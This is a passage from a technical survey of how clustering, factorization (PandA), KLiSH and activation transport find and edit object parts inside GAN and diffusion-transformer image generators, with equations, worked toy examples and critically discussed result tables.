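Pakhomov and colleagues tested their clusters independently, which *Editing in Style* did not do. They generated a large set of images, labelled every pixel with its nearest cluster, and trained a segmentation network on the labelled images. They named the clusters using CLIP, a network that scores how well a text matches an image. They then ran the segmentation network on real photographs and compared its output with masks drawn by people.

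On a dataset with eight facial parts, the clusters reached an mIoU of 73.1%, compared with 70.0% and 69.0% for two methods that used 16 and 30 hand-labelled images. With a longer list of parts, the clusters reached 62.5%, compared with 70.5% for a network trained on all the human labels. Pakhomov and colleagues left earrings and necklaces out of that list because StyleGAN draws them poorly. On close-up images of eyes, where the parts are simpler, the clusters scored 82.4% and the trained network 84.1%.

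Clustering sometimes missed features that people might want to control but that occur in few images, such as glasses, hats and beards. Pakhomov and colleagues got around this by first editing the latent codes so that nearly every sample had, say, glasses, which then formed their own cluster. Clustering earlier layers gave coarser but more meaningful regions.

*Self-Supervised One-Shot Learning for Automatic Segmentation of StyleGAN Images* (2023) compares single-layer k-means with a method that merges positions step by step using features from all layers. Both methods divided human and animal faces into meaningful regions, so the regions don't seem to depend on one algorithm. These results support the view that position clusters correspond to parts people recognise, but the comparison doesn't test whether the channels with high $M$ control those parts.

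### Different faces use different channels

The contribution matrix is an average over 200 images, which assumes that the same channels matter for a feature such as hair in every image. In *Retrieve in Style*, Chong, Chu and colleagues (2021) doubted this. They computed the hair scores for each image separately and clustered the images by those scores, again with spherical k-means. Each cluster contained similar hairstyles and had its own set of most active channels. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that eight channels for bangs each produced a different hairstyle.

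Chong and colleagues therefore computed $M$ from just the target and the reference, keeping the larger of the two scores for each channel. They also replaced the greedy rule with a softmax over the regions:

$$q_{k,c} = \frac{\exp(M_{k,c}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(M_{j,c}/\tau)}, \qquad \tau = 0.1.$$

Suppose the only regions are the eyes, nose and mouth, and a channel scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for them. Its values of $q$ are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01, so an edit to the eyes changes the channel almost fully and an edit to the mouth barely changes it. The rule needs no budget, and the same $\tau$ worked for all pairs of images.

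They compared the two methods on photographs of real faces, using an encoder to find a latent code for each one. The older method changed the skin tone in every kind of transfer, and copying a mouth also altered the eyes and nose. It failed to copy a beard, while the new method could add one even to a woman's face. Collins and colleagues had tested only generated images, and Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) also warn in *Exploiting Spatial Dimensions of Latent in GAN for Real-time Image Editing* that the method works much less well on real images.

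The older method had a better (lower) FID than the new one. In a version of the score that corrects for sample size, unedited StyleGAN2 images got 2.44, the older method 3.47 and the new one 3.73. Chong and colleagues attribute the difference to the new method's ability to create faces that are rare in the training photographs, such as bald women. This is plausible, and it would mean that FID penalizes some edits for doing what the user requested.

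Chong and colleagues also tested the scores by searching for faces with a similar eye, nose, mouth or hair region, then using attribute classifiers to check whether the faces matched. For mouths, the attributes matched in 81.1% of cases when the search used the new scores and 75.8% when it used the averaged ones. For the other three parts, the methods differed by less than one percentage point. The averaged scores were at a disadvantage because tuning them for every image was impractical, so the researchers used one fixed setting.

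Their results show that in this method, a region people can name, such as hair, does not correspond to a single list of channels.

### Editing single facial movements

In *Perceptually Validated Precise Local Editing for Facial Action Units with StyleGAN*, Zindancıoğlu and Sezgin (2021) used the clusters as masks to change one action unit at a time. Action units are the basic facial movements in a coding system from psychology, such as raising the inner brow or tightening the lips.

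They found latent codes for 10,323 photographs and used software to rate 16 action units in each. They then trained a network to predict these ratings from the latent code. To edit a face, they either adjusted its code step by step until the network predicted the desired ratings, or used the network's weights to find a fixed direction for each action unit and moved the code along it. Both kinds of edit are global, and the fixed-direction method, which is faster, was especially prone to changing other parts of the face. People who lower their brows in the training photographs often tighten their lips too, so the edits produced both movements together.

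The clusters were meant to prevent unwanted changes. Zindancıoğlu and Sezgin clustered the positions of a 32×32 layer. To decide which clusters each action unit should be allowed to change, they applied every edit to 180 neutral faces and measured how much the activations in each cluster changed. These measurements included the unwanted changes. Raising the inner brow, for instance, had its largest effect in a cluster on the nose. They therefore also used visual inspection to choose the final list.

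With the mask $m$, which is 1 in the permitted clusters and 0 elsewhere, one can restrict an edit by combining two sets of activations:

$$A_{\text{local}} = (1 - m) \odot A_{\text{original}} + m \odot A_{\text{edited}}.$$

The later layers then blend the patch into the face. A slower alternative is to search for a latent code whose image matches the edited face inside the mask and the original face outside it.

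The first of these edits closely resembles feature blending, which misplaced noses. It works better here because both sets of activations come from the same person, usually in the same pose. Zindancıoğlu and Sezgin acknowledge that it would produce artefacts if the activations came from different people.

They copy all the channels inside a region because they distrust selection by $M$. Even the highest-scoring channels for the mouth, eyes and nose were visibly active in other parts of the face. Chong and colleagues assume that each channel belongs to one facial feature, but the gradient test by Wu and colleagues suggests that this holds for only a minority of channels. However, a channel's activity in one part of its map doesn't prove that it affects that part of the image. The comparison with *Editing in Style* is also based on just a few example pictures.

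In the study, 23 participants also rated faces edited to give one person the expression of another. The comparison methods were StarGAN, GANimation and Cascade EF-GAN, three networks that can edit expressions. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the methods were equally good.

| What participants rated | Rival | Result for the StyleGAN method | p-value |
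|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of artefacts | All three | Better | Below 0.001 |
| Preservation of identity | All three | Better | Below 0.05 |
| Transfer of the expression | StarGAN | Better | Below 0.01 |
| Transfer of the expression | GANimation | Better | 0.11 |
| Transfer of the expression | Cascade EF-GAN | Worse | 0.43 |

Zindancıoğlu and Sezgin call the advantage over GANimation significant, but its p-value of 0.11 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The lower artefact ratings are the clearest result, though StyleGAN may account for much of this because it generates very realistic faces whatever the editing method.

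In the abstract, the researchers present these ratings as validation of the local editing. However, according to the paper's description, they made the rated images by adjusting the whole latent code until the predicted action units matched the target expression, with no mention of cluster masks. We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether the clusters made the edits more precise. One could test this by showing participants the same edit with and without the mask and asking whether anything changed that shouldn't have.

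## Parts found by factorization and by linear separation

Clustering image positions with k-means gives regions but no direct way to change them. Collins and colleagues had to score the channels in a second step, and their edits could only copy a part from another image. Two later methods, PandA and KLiSH, also find parts in a GAN's activations without labels. PandA factorizes the activations, which gives both the parts and changes that a user can apply to them. KLiSH is designed to produce more accurate regions by merging small clusters that a simple classifier confuses with one another.

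### A table split into parts and appearances

The name PandA stands for "parts and appearances". Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues (2022), in *PandA*, took the activations of one layer for image $i$ and wrote them as a table $Z_i$, with a row for each channel and a column for each position. They approximated it by a product of three smaller tables:

$$Z_i \approx A \Lambda_i P^\top.$$

Each column of $P$ is a part, which gives every position on the grid a weight of zero or more. Each column of $A$ is an appearance, a combination of channel values that might correspond to skin or sky. All images share $A$ and $P$, and only $\Lambda_i$ differs. Its entry $\lambda_{jk}$ measures how strongly appearance $j$ is present in part $k$.

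The four invented channels from the k-means example show how this works. Let one part be the top row of the image and the other the bottom row, so that the columns of $P$ are $(1,1,0,0)/\sqrt2$ and $(0,0,1,1)/\sqrt2$. Let the first appearance consist of the first two channels in equal amounts and the second of the last two, which gives $A$ the same two columns. The best coefficients are then

$$\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix} 17 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 17.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

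These four numbers reproduce the sixteen activations with a total squared error of 3.5. The large diagonal entries mean that the first appearance occurs mostly at the top and the second mostly at the bottom.

### Fitting the factors

To find $A$ and $P$, PandA minimizes the squared error over many generated images:

$$\min_{A,P} \sum_i \left\| Z_i - A\,(A^\top Z_i P)\,P^\top \right\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to } P \ge 0.$$

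The expression in brackets computes the coefficients $\Lambda_i$, and the matrices outside the brackets convert them back into activations. Because both steps use the same matrices, accurate reconstruction favors columns that are close to length 1 and nearly perpendicular to each other. If $P$ had only one column, with length 2, the reconstruction would make that part's activations four times too large.

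The constraint on $P$ then limits how much the parts overlap, because two columns without negative entries can be at right angles only if no position has a positive weight in both. In practice the columns are only approximately at right angles, so parts can overlap a little, and the weights within a part can vary between positions. When Oldfield and colleagues removed the constraint, every part spread over the whole image.

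The algorithm starts with small random weights in $P$. For $A$ it starts with the singular vectors that account for most of the activations' total squared size. It then alternates between two gradient steps with step size $\eta$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error above:

$$P \leftarrow \max\{0,\; P - \eta \nabla_P \mathcal{L}\}, \qquad A \leftarrow A - \eta \nabla_A \mathcal{L}.$$

The first step updates $P$ while $A$ stays fixed, and sets any negative weight to zero. The second updates $A$ using the new $P$. As with k-means, the procedure may not reach the best solution, though the results depended little on the random initial values of $P$. The user again chooses the number of parts. With few parts, one covers the whole face, but the eyebrows and teeth become separate parts when there are more.

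### k-means with graded membership

PandA is closer to k-means than it looks. In a journal paper that extends the method, Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear Models of Parts and Appearances in Generative Adversarial Networks*, held $A$ fixed, with columns of length 1 at right angles, and rewrote the objective for $P$ as

$$\min_{P \ge 0} \sum_i \left[ -2\,\text{tr}(P^\top W_i P) + \text{tr}(P P^\top W_i P P^\top) \right], \qquad W_i = (A^\top Z_i)^\top (A^\top Z_i).$$

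$W_i$ lists the similarity of every pair of positions in image $i$. The first term is the k-means objective, except that a position can have graded weights instead of belonging to exactly one cluster. The second term encourages the columns to be orthogonal. PandA therefore differs from k-means mainly in allowing graded weights.

The methods also differ in how they treat location, which matters more for real images. The clusters of Collins and colleagues ignored location, but PandA gives each grid position one set of weights for the whole dataset. This assumes that the eyes are in about the same place in every image, which is true of aligned portraits but not of animals in varied poses.

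Oldfield and colleagues therefore added an optional refinement, which keeps $A$ fixed and adjusts $P$ to a single image. A hundred steps took 127 milliseconds at one layer. In the 2024 paper, they reported that the refinement can fail at layers with a fine grid when there are few parts. In one picture of a cat, it put the face and ears into the same part. They suspected that the algorithm was comparing too many unrelated positions, so they set the similarity of two positions to zero unless each was among the other's nearest neighbours. This separated the face from the ears in that picture.

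### Adding an appearance to a part

To edit an image, PandA adds appearance $a_j$ at part $k$ and lets the later layers compute the result:

$$Z_i' = Z_i + \alpha\, a_j \hat{p}_k^\top.$$

Here $\hat{p}_k$ is the normalized part and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the toy example, adding the second appearance to the top part with $\alpha = 10$ raises the last two channels by 5 at both top positions. The third channel's map goes from (0, 1, 9, 9) to (5, 6, 9, 9), and the top of the image becomes more like the bottom. No other position changes at this layer.

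The user can also redraw a part. For example, Oldfield and colleagues enlarged a single eye by cutting the eye part in half, which the other methods in their comparison could not do.

Since the method needs only a grid of activations, it works on any convolutional generator. It was tested on Progressive GAN, BigGAN and three generations of StyleGAN, with images of faces, paintings, animals, scenes and ImageNet objects. All five generators had an appearance that corresponded to the background. Adding it at an object's location removed the object and filled the gap with background that suited the picture.

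But PandA's edits come without labels, so somebody has to find the pair that opens a mouth. Oldfield and colleagues used eight parts and 512 appearances for their main face comparison, which gives 4,096 pairs, and each can be added or subtracted. The starting values help a little because they put the most prominent appearances first, and those are the easiest to recognise.

### How local the edits were

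To measure locality, Oldfield and colleagues divided the size of the pixel change outside a target region by the size of the change inside it, and averaged this ratio over 10,000 faces, so a lower score means a more local edit. They compared PandA with StyleSpace and four other methods. GANSpace and SeFa find directions in the latent code without labels, and LowRankGAN and ReSeFa look for directions that affect a region marked by the user.

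| Method | Eyes | Nose | Open mouth | Smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandA | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| StyleSpace | 1.26 | 1.70 | 1.24 | 2.06 |
| LowRankGAN | 1.78 | 5.07 | 1.82 | 2.31 |
| ReSeFa | 2.21 | 2.92 | 1.69 | 1.87 |
| GANSpace | 2.80 | 4.89 | 3.25 | 2.44 |
| SeFa | 5.01 | 6.89 | 3.45 | 5.04 |

A score near 1 means that the total change outside the region is about as large as the change inside. Because the outside is much larger, such an edit is still concentrated in the region. If the eyes covered 5% of the image, an edit that changed every pixel equally would score about 4.4 (taking "size" to be the usual Euclidean length). A score of 1.04 would mean that a typical pixel in the eyes changed about four times as much as one elsewhere.

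On six further edits, including darker eyebrows and a sideways glance, PandA scored between 0.41 and 0.80 and StyleSpace between 1.50 and 2.52.

This tests control because it measures how an intervention changes the pixels, but it covers only one aspect of control. The ratio would be just as good if the edit filled the eyes with noise. PandA also has a built-in advantage because it changes activations only at the chosen part, while the methods it is compared with change codes or channels that affect the whole image. Oldfield and colleagues give much the same explanation for its lead. Testing whether the learned appearances contribute anything would require adding random directions at the same part, which might score nearly as well.

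The FID scores are somewhat reassuring about realism. PandA's four edits scored between 28.91 and 29.91, and its rivals' between 29.18 and 31.73, apart from one GANSpace edit at 46.85. Still, Oldfield and colleagues warn that editing activations tends to produce more artefacts than editing latent codes, and that PandA's edits don't always look photorealistic. Strict locality can also be a fault, because removing a tree leaves its shadow on the ground.

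The clearest gain is speed. Training for the main comparison took 0.87 minutes, compared with 177 for StyleSpace, 324 for LowRankGAN and 348 for ReSeFa. These figures don't include the time a person spends searching for useful edits.

### When the average is a poor guide

The mean is a poor summary of a long, thin group. KLiSH starts from this weakness of k-means, which PandA doesn't address. Suppose the positions in one class have the values (0, 0), (5, 0) and (10, 0) in two channels, and those in another have (0, 2), (5, 2) and (10, 2). Grouping the positions by class gives a total squared distance of 100 from the group means. Putting the two rightmost points in one group and the other four in another gives only 31, so k-means scores the wrong grouping as better, even though a straight line separates the two classes perfectly.

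Xu, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Extracting Semantic Knowledge from GANs with Unsupervised Learning*, found the same problem in real generators. They used a segmentation network to label positions in generated faces, computed the mean activations of each class, and assigned new positions to the class with the nearest mean. For StyleGAN2, this reached an mIoU of 49.6%, compared with 82.7% for a linear classifier trained on such labels. Since even the means of the correct classes classify positions poorly, running k-means more often or from better starting points would not solve the problem.

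The idea that a linear classifier is enough to segment generated images comes from *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks* (Xu and Zheng, 2021). Their classifier enlarges the activation maps of all layers to the size of the image. At each pixel, it computes a weighted sum of the channels for every class and picks the class with the highest sum. They trained it on 51,200 generated images and compared it with two nonlinear networks. For seven of nine generators, its mIoU was at most 3.4% lower, in relative terms, than that of the best network. The gap was larger for the StyleGAN generators of churches (6.3%) and bedrooms (7.8%). Xu and colleagues leave out these two gaps when they summarize the result.

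KLiSH needs a stronger property. It isn't enough for the right class to have the highest sum. For every class $k$ there must be weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ such that

$$w_k \cdot x + b_k > 1 \;\text{ if } x \text{ is in class } k, \qquad w_k \cdot x + b_k < -1 \;\text{ otherwise.}$$

This property requires one flat boundary to separate each class from all the others at once, with a margin on both sides. To see how well it holds, Xu and colleagues trained support vector machines (SVMs), the usual tool for finding such a boundary, on the segmentation labels. In six of nine generators, the SVMs came within about 5% of the ordinary linear classifier. The largest gap was again for StyleGAN bedrooms, where the SVMs scored 30.9% and the linear classifier scored 37.3%.

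### Merging what the classifier confuses

KLiSH (K-means with Linear Separability Heuristic) has no labels, so it looks for groups that an SVM can separate easily, assuming that such groups are more likely to be real classes.

1. Generate 256 images, resize the activation maps of several layers to a common grid, and stack them, so that each position has up to about 1,000 values.
2. Run k-means with far more clusters than needed, such as 100. Most of these small clusters lie within a single class.
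3. Train one SVM per cluster and compute the IoU between the positions that it accepts and the cluster itself. Remove the clusters with unusually low IoU, which often straddle a border between classes, and run k-means again from the remaining centres.
4. Train new SVMs and find the cluster with the lowest IoU.
5. Merge it with the cluster that the SVMs confuse with it most. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until one cluster is left.

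KLiSH measures confusion between two clusters by turning each SVM's scores into confidences between 0 and 1 and taking the cosine similarity of the two clusters' confidences over all positions. Suppose the confidences at four positions are (0.6, 0.5, 0, 0) for one fragment of hair, (0.5, 0.6, 0.1, 0) for another and (0, 0, 0, 1) for the nose. The two hair fragments have a similarity of about 0.98 to each other and 0 to the nose, so the hair fragments merge.

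The six points from before show why merging can repair a class that k-means has split. If each point is its own cluster, no straight line can separate (5, 0) from both (0, 0) and (10, 0), because (5, 0) lies between them. Its SVM performs poorly, so the cluster has to merge. The test is less useful when a class is split into two pieces, because a line can separate the left half of a strip from everything else, and both halves can then look like real classes.

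The SVMs don't determine the number of classes either. The user looks through the stages and picks one, or sets a minimum IoU in advance.

### Agreement with segmentation labels

Xu and colleagues compared KLiSH with three other algorithms on face generators: k-means, the hierarchical clustering that Kafri and colleagues had used, and KASP, a fast approximation of spectral clustering, which groups items by their pairwise similarities. To score the results, they used a greedy procedure that assigned each cluster to the class that raised the mIoU most. The reference masks came from a segmentation network. The last column of the table gives the mIoU of SVMs trained with labels on the same generator.

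| Generator | K | k-means | KASP | Hierarchical (better of two) | KLiSH | SVMs trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 26 | 52.6 | 48.9 | 46.9 | 56.3 | 81.7 |
| StyleGAN | 30 | 38.5 | 33.5 | 31.7 | 45.7 | 72.2 |
| Progressive GAN | 26 | 17.4 | 19.0 | 19.2 | 29.0 | 66.4 |

KLiSH scores highest in every comparison, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Each score is the best of five trials, and the paper doesn't report the spread. Hierarchical clustering needs so much memory that it was run on only 16 small images, with 1/256 as many positions as the other methods. For StyleGAN2 and Progressive GAN, the k-means scores at K = 26 and K = 30 are identical on all three measures, which is unlikely for separate runs and may be a copying error. KLiSH's lead doesn't depend on those entries, because it also scored higher than k-means at K = 20, by 2.5 points for StyleGAN2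 and 7.9 for Progressive GAN.

Xu and colleagues name a lack of linear separability as the main way KLiSH could fail, but the last column shows that it can also miss most classes when they are largely separable. In Progressive GAN, SVMs trained with labels reached 66.4% and KLiSH only 29.0%. Many boundaries can divide the activations neatly, and few of them need to match a distinction that people make.

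In a second test, Xu and colleagues trained a segmentation network on 50,000 generated images with KLiSH masks, then compared its output on photographs of real people with masks drawn by hand. The network reached an mIoU of 47.2%, against 36.6% with hierarchical clustering. The linear classifier of Xu and Zheng reached 47.1% after training on one labelled image and 58.5% after ten, so KLiSH saved users from labelling about one image for this task. KLiSH never detected hats or earrings, and the network had trouble with a hand in front of a face, which is rare in the training images.

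### From a mask to an edit

These KLiSH scores all measure segmentation, not control. Oldfield and colleagues also tested PandA on segmentation. Masks from its background appearance reached a mean IoU of 0.65 on dogs and 0.46 on faces, compared with 0.48 and 0.37 for a method designed to separate foreground from background. Adding the same appearance to an image also made objects disappear, which is evidence of control, but the paper shows this only in example images.

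KLiSH does not include such an edit. Its weights $w_k$ also form a direction in channel space, so one could add them to the activations as PandA adds an appearance. But adding weights that detect hair might not produce hair, because the detector may rely on a channel that is active when hair is present but has no effect on the pixels.

Xu and colleagues instead trained a second network, GauGAN, which turns a painted mask into an image, on pairs of generated images and KLiSH masks. Users could then paint round eyes on a cat, triangular sunglasses on a person or extra wheels on a car. This gives precise control over shape, whereas PandA could only apply one of its learned appearances. But training took about 100 hours on eight graphics cards for each dataset, and the only evidence is selected pictures. The method also doesn't show how the original GAN could be steered, because GauGAN draws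 the edited image.

Xu and Zheng had already found a way to use masks with the original generator. The user supplies the desired mask, and an optimizer adjusts the latent code until the linear classifier's mask for the new image matches it. With a classifier trained on eight labelled images, the match between the requested and resulting layouts scored 39.4 for faces and 21.7 for bedrooms, compared with 34.3 and 17.3 when a full segmentation network replaced the classifier. The segmentation network did better only on churches, with 23.1 against 19.6. KLiSH's SVMs could in principle replace the labelled classifier, so that the procedure would need no labels. Hats and glasses would probably remain difficult, since Xu and Zheng got poorer images for both, which they attributed to their rarity in the training data.

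## Clustering in diffusion transformers

Most of the experiments so far used GANs or VAEs, but many current text-to-image models are diffusion transformers. Turri and colleagues studied five of them: FLUX.1-schnell, FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.2-klein, Qwen-Image and SANA1.5. They argue that a few channels with unusually large values carry much of the prompt's content, and that copying those channels from one image to another gives some control over the result.

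This method chooses channels by ranking them by size. It uses clustering only on the positions in the image, which k-means splits into two groups. The intervention then changes the chosen channels at the positions in only one group.

### Image tokens, text tokens and massive activations

A diffusion transformer divides the compressed image into small patches and represents each one by an image token, a vector with one value per channel. The prompt enters as text tokens, which are vectors of the same length. Four of the five models process image and text tokens in separate streams, each with its own weights, for at least part of the network. The streams exchange information through attention, which lets each token draw on the others. The fifth model, SANA1.5, has a single stream.

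Some channels have far larger values than the rest at every image token. In *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations*, Gan, Tu and colleagues (2025) call a value massive if it is about 100 times the median magnitude. By this standard, they found one massive channel in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and two in FLUX.1 (channels 154 and 1446). The FLUX.1 channels averaged about 41 and −32, compared with a median of 0.13.

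They traced these values to the way each block updates the hidden state $z$:

$$z^{k+1} = z^k + \alpha_k \odot D_k(z^k, t, c).$$

$D_k$ is the output of block $k$, and $\alpha_k$ contains one multiplier per channel. The model computes these multipliers from the denoising step $t$ and the prompt $c$. The massive channels are the ones with the largest multipliers.

Turri and colleagues define massive channels more loosely. For each image and layer, they average each channel over all the tokens of one stream, rank the channels by the absolute value of this mean, and call the top $k$ massive, whatever $k$ is. With $k = 12$ in FLUX.1, their definition would include about ten channels that Gan and colleagues don't count as massive.

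### From a ranking to a mask

Take four invented image tokens, two on a dog and two on the grass behind it, with three channels.

| Token | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 41 | 7 | 5 |
| Dog 2 | 41 | 6 | 5 |
| Grass 1 | 40 | 1 | −5 |
| Grass 2 | 40 | 0 | −5 |

The absolute means are 40.5, 3.5 and 0, so with $k = 2$ the method keeps P and Q. It drops R, although R separates the dog from the grass more clearly than either of them, because it ranks by the size of the average rather than by the difference between parts of the image.

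k-means with K = 2 then groups the tokens by P and Q alone. The squared distance is 1 between the two dog tokens and 37 between the first dog token and the first grass token, so the dog and the grass form separate clusters. Subtracting 40 from every value of P would leave all the distances unchanged. The large average that got P selected therefore plays no part in the clustering, and Q does nearly all the work.

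In the last step, Turri and colleagues determine which cluster is the subject. They rescale each channel to run from 0 to 1, add up the rescaled values at each token, and average the sums over each cluster. The cluster with the higher average becomes the mask. Here the dog cluster averages 1.93 and the grass cluster 0.07.

This rule depends on the sign of the values. If P were −41 on the dog and −40 on the grass, P would rank just as high and give the same clusters. But rescaling would turn −41 into 0 and −40 into 1, and the rule would select the grass, with 1.07 against 0.93 for the dog. One of the two massive channels in FLUX.1 has a negative average, so this could happen in a real model.

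### Switching channels off

Turri and colleagues first tested whether the large channels matter. They zeroed the top $k$ channels in one stream, at every layer and denoising step, and compared the result with zeroing the bottom $k$. They generated 5,000 images per model from ImageNet class names.

Zeroing the top channels sharply reduced image quality and the match with the prompt in all five models, while zeroing the bottom channels had a limited effect. Changing either stream reduced the match with the prompt by a similar amount. Changing the image stream worsened FID and a visual appeal score more, so the text stream seems to matter more for what the image shows than for whether it looks plausible.

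The test builds on earlier work by Pham, Zhang and colleagues. *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers* (2026) removed values from the vector that encodes the image class and denoising step. In one model, removing the 448 smallest of 1,152 values raised FID only from 7.17 to 7.21. Removing the two largest raised it to 7.85, and removing the eight largest destroyed the images, raising it to 524.

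Neither experiment shows that the large values carry meaning. Zeroing channel P in the example moves every token by 40 or more, while zeroing R moves each by 5, so zeroing the top channels would probably do more damage even if they held only a constant that later layers rely on. A better test would replace each top channel with its average, which would remove any information about the image but keep the constant.

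### Does the mask find the subject?

To test the masks, Turri and colleagues generated images for 1,600 prompts and compared each mask with one from BiRefNet, a network trained to separate the main subject from the background. They made each mask from the activations of 12 channels at the last denoising step. In FLUX.2-klein, the mIoU reached about 0.5 at the best layer. Masks from the 12 lowest-ranked channels stayed around 0.2 at every layer, and masks from 12 random channels fell in between.

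The appendix defines mIoU as the mean of two scores, one for the subject and one for the background. Assigning each token to one or the other by coin toss would score about 0.28 if the subject covered a tenth of the image and 0.33 if it covered half. The top channels do clearly better than chance, though a score of 0.5 still means many tokens are misclassified. The lowest channels do worse than chance, perhaps because the scoring rule often picks the wrong cluster as the subject. The random channels are therefore a better comparison.

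The layer whose clusters match the subject most closely differs so much between models that finding it also requires reference masks. It was layer 11 in FLUX.1-dev, 10 in FLUX.2-klein, 44 in Qwen-Image and 56, the last, in FLUX.1-schnell. The transport experiments below worked best in the middle third of each network, which contains this layer only in FLUX.2-klein.

### Copying channels inside the mask

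The main experiment, activation transport, resembles hybridization in GANs but is restricted to a region. Turri and colleagues generate a source image and a target image from the same initial noise with two different prompts. While generating the target, they overwrite part of its hidden state:

$$\tilde{X}^T = X^T \odot (1 - M) + X^S \odot M, \qquad M = p\,m^\top.$$

$X^S$ and $X^T$ are the image-token activations of the source and the target. The vector $p$ is 1 for tokens inside the source's mask, and $m$ is 1 for the selected channels. A value therefore comes from the source only if both its token and its channel are selected. The copying happens at the middle layers in every denoising step.

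Copying text-token channels as well brought little or no benefit. The best setting copied the top 1,024 image channels, or 512 in SANA1.5. In FLUX.1-dev, 1,024 is a third of the 3,072 channels, so the intervention changes far more than the 12 channels that define the mask.

Turri and colleagues measured success on 3,515 pairs of prompts. They multiplied the merged image's similarity to the source by its similarity to the target, so that a copy of either image scores poorly. The table gives this product, where higher is better, with similarity measured using DINOv2, a recognition network trained without labels. For the second column, a language model merged the two prompts into one. The third column gives the best version tested of averaging the compressed images instead of the activations.

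| Model | One merged prompt | Averaged images | Transport without mask | Transport with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 15.5 | 18.5 | 3.0 | 20.1 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 14.4 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 19.2 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 16.9 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 12.5 | 15.9 | 4.0 | 18.0 |
| SANA1.5 | 18.0 | 14.9 | 5.3 | 17.0 |

Transport with the mask scores highest in three models. In FLUX.1-dev, averaging the two compressed images at a single step does slightly better, and in SANA1.5 the merged prompt does. Merged prompts match the two texts better than transport does, by 1.7 to 5.4 points on a similar product, in every model except Qwen-Image, where transport leads by 0.5. Turri and colleagues chose the layers and the number of channels on the same prompt pairs they used for the final comparison, which probably inflates their method's scores slightly.

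The mask makes the largest difference. Without it, the result is almost a copy of the source, with a similarity of 96 to 99 out of 100 in four models and nearly 100 in FLUX.1-dev. The selected channels are thus enough to determine nearly the whole image, and only the choice of tokens separates the subject from the rest.

### Random channels and random masks

Turri and colleagues also repeated the procedure copying different channels or using a different mask, a comparison missing from most of the GAN studies. The scores are again products of DINOv2 similarities.

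| Model | Top channels | Lowest channels, same mask | Random channels, same mask | Top channels, random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 20.1 | 18.6 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 19.2 | 17.4 | 18.5 | 16.0 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 19.1 | 19.2 | 19.1 | 18.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 18.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 14.9 |
| SANA1.5 | 15.7 | 15.7 | 16.0 | 14.7 |

(SANA1.5 scores lower here than in the previous table, probably because this test copied 1,024 channels instead of 512.)

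They conclude that the top channels do best across all models. That holds strongly for Qwen-Image, where copying random channels left the target almost unchanged. In FLUX.2-klein and SANA1.5, however, the choice of which 1,024 channels to copy makes no real difference on this measure, and the top channels lead by less than two points on the study's two other measures. Copying so many channels at so many layers may be enough to transfer the subject, regardless of which channels are copied.

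The last column shows how much the k-means mask raised the score compared with a random mask: by 3.1 to 4.5 points in three models, 1.0 in SANA1.5 and 0.4 in FLUX.2-klein. In FLUX.2-klein, the model used in the main segmentation test, the k-means mask matched the subject fairly well but hardly improved the intervention.

### Putting a photographed subject in a new scene

The second application takes the subject of a photograph, such as someone's dog, and places it in a scene described by a prompt. DreamBench++, a test set for this task, has 150 subject photographs. A text-to-image model has no activations for a photograph it did not generate, so Turri and colleagues first used an existing method, TokenVerse, to make the model reproduce the photograph. Transport itself needs no training, but TokenVerse trains a small network for 1,400 steps for each example.

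TokenVerse can also transfer the subject by itself, so it is the natural comparison. The joint score is the similarity to the photograph multiplied by the match with the prompt.

| Model | Joint score, TokenVerse | Joint score, transport | Prompt match, TokenVerse | Prompt match, transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 57.5 | 60.8 | 85.9 | 82.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 55.3 | 58.1 | 82.5 | 75.3 |
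| FLUX.2-klein | 63.4 | 65.7 | 86.9 | 84.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 58.2 | 62.6 | 85.5 | 81.9 |
| SANA1.5 | 56.7 | 56.8 | 86.6 | 79.1 |

On automatic scores, transport preserves the subject better but follows the prompt less closely, by 2.2 to 7.5 points. This contradicts Turri and colleagues' claim that the gain doesn't come at the expense of the prompt. In their user study, however, raters preferred transport in all five models, both for likeness to the subject and for match with the prompt, where it won between 60% and 71% of comparisons. Automatic scores and human raters can disagree about what counts as following a prompt, and here the raters are the better evidence.

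The paper also reports that transport matches dedicated editing models. The exact match comes from FLUX.2-klein, which can already take a photograph as input. Transport used activations from the model's own processing of the photograph, and the joint score was 66.8, the same as the model achieves without transport.

With K = 2, the method can move a whole dog but can't move its ears separately. Turri and colleagues acknowledge that the masks don't distinguish between objects or parts within the subject. GAN researchers who used more clusters could edit eyes and noses separately, but they worked with faces, which vary much less than the images here.

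### Outliers, detail or content

Earlier papers gave these channels a much smaller role, and Gan, Tu and colleagues treated them as a nuisance. They matched points between photographs, such as the left ears of two different cows, by comparing tokens with cosine similarity. A large value common to all tokens makes them look alike even when their other channels differ. For example, the invented tokens (40, 1, 0) and (40, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.999, but without the first channel it is 0. In FLUX.1, passing the tokens through one of the model's normalization layers, which shrinks the massive channels, raised the share of correct matches from 29.9% to 65.3%. Zeroing the channels that were still too large raised it to 67.1%.

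We can infer little about generation from this result, because a channel that is useless for matching can still be essential for generating an image. The result is also consistent with the k-means masks. A channel with a constant value affects cosine similarity but not the Euclidean distances used in ordinary k-means, and the mask also uses channels other than the one or two massive ones.

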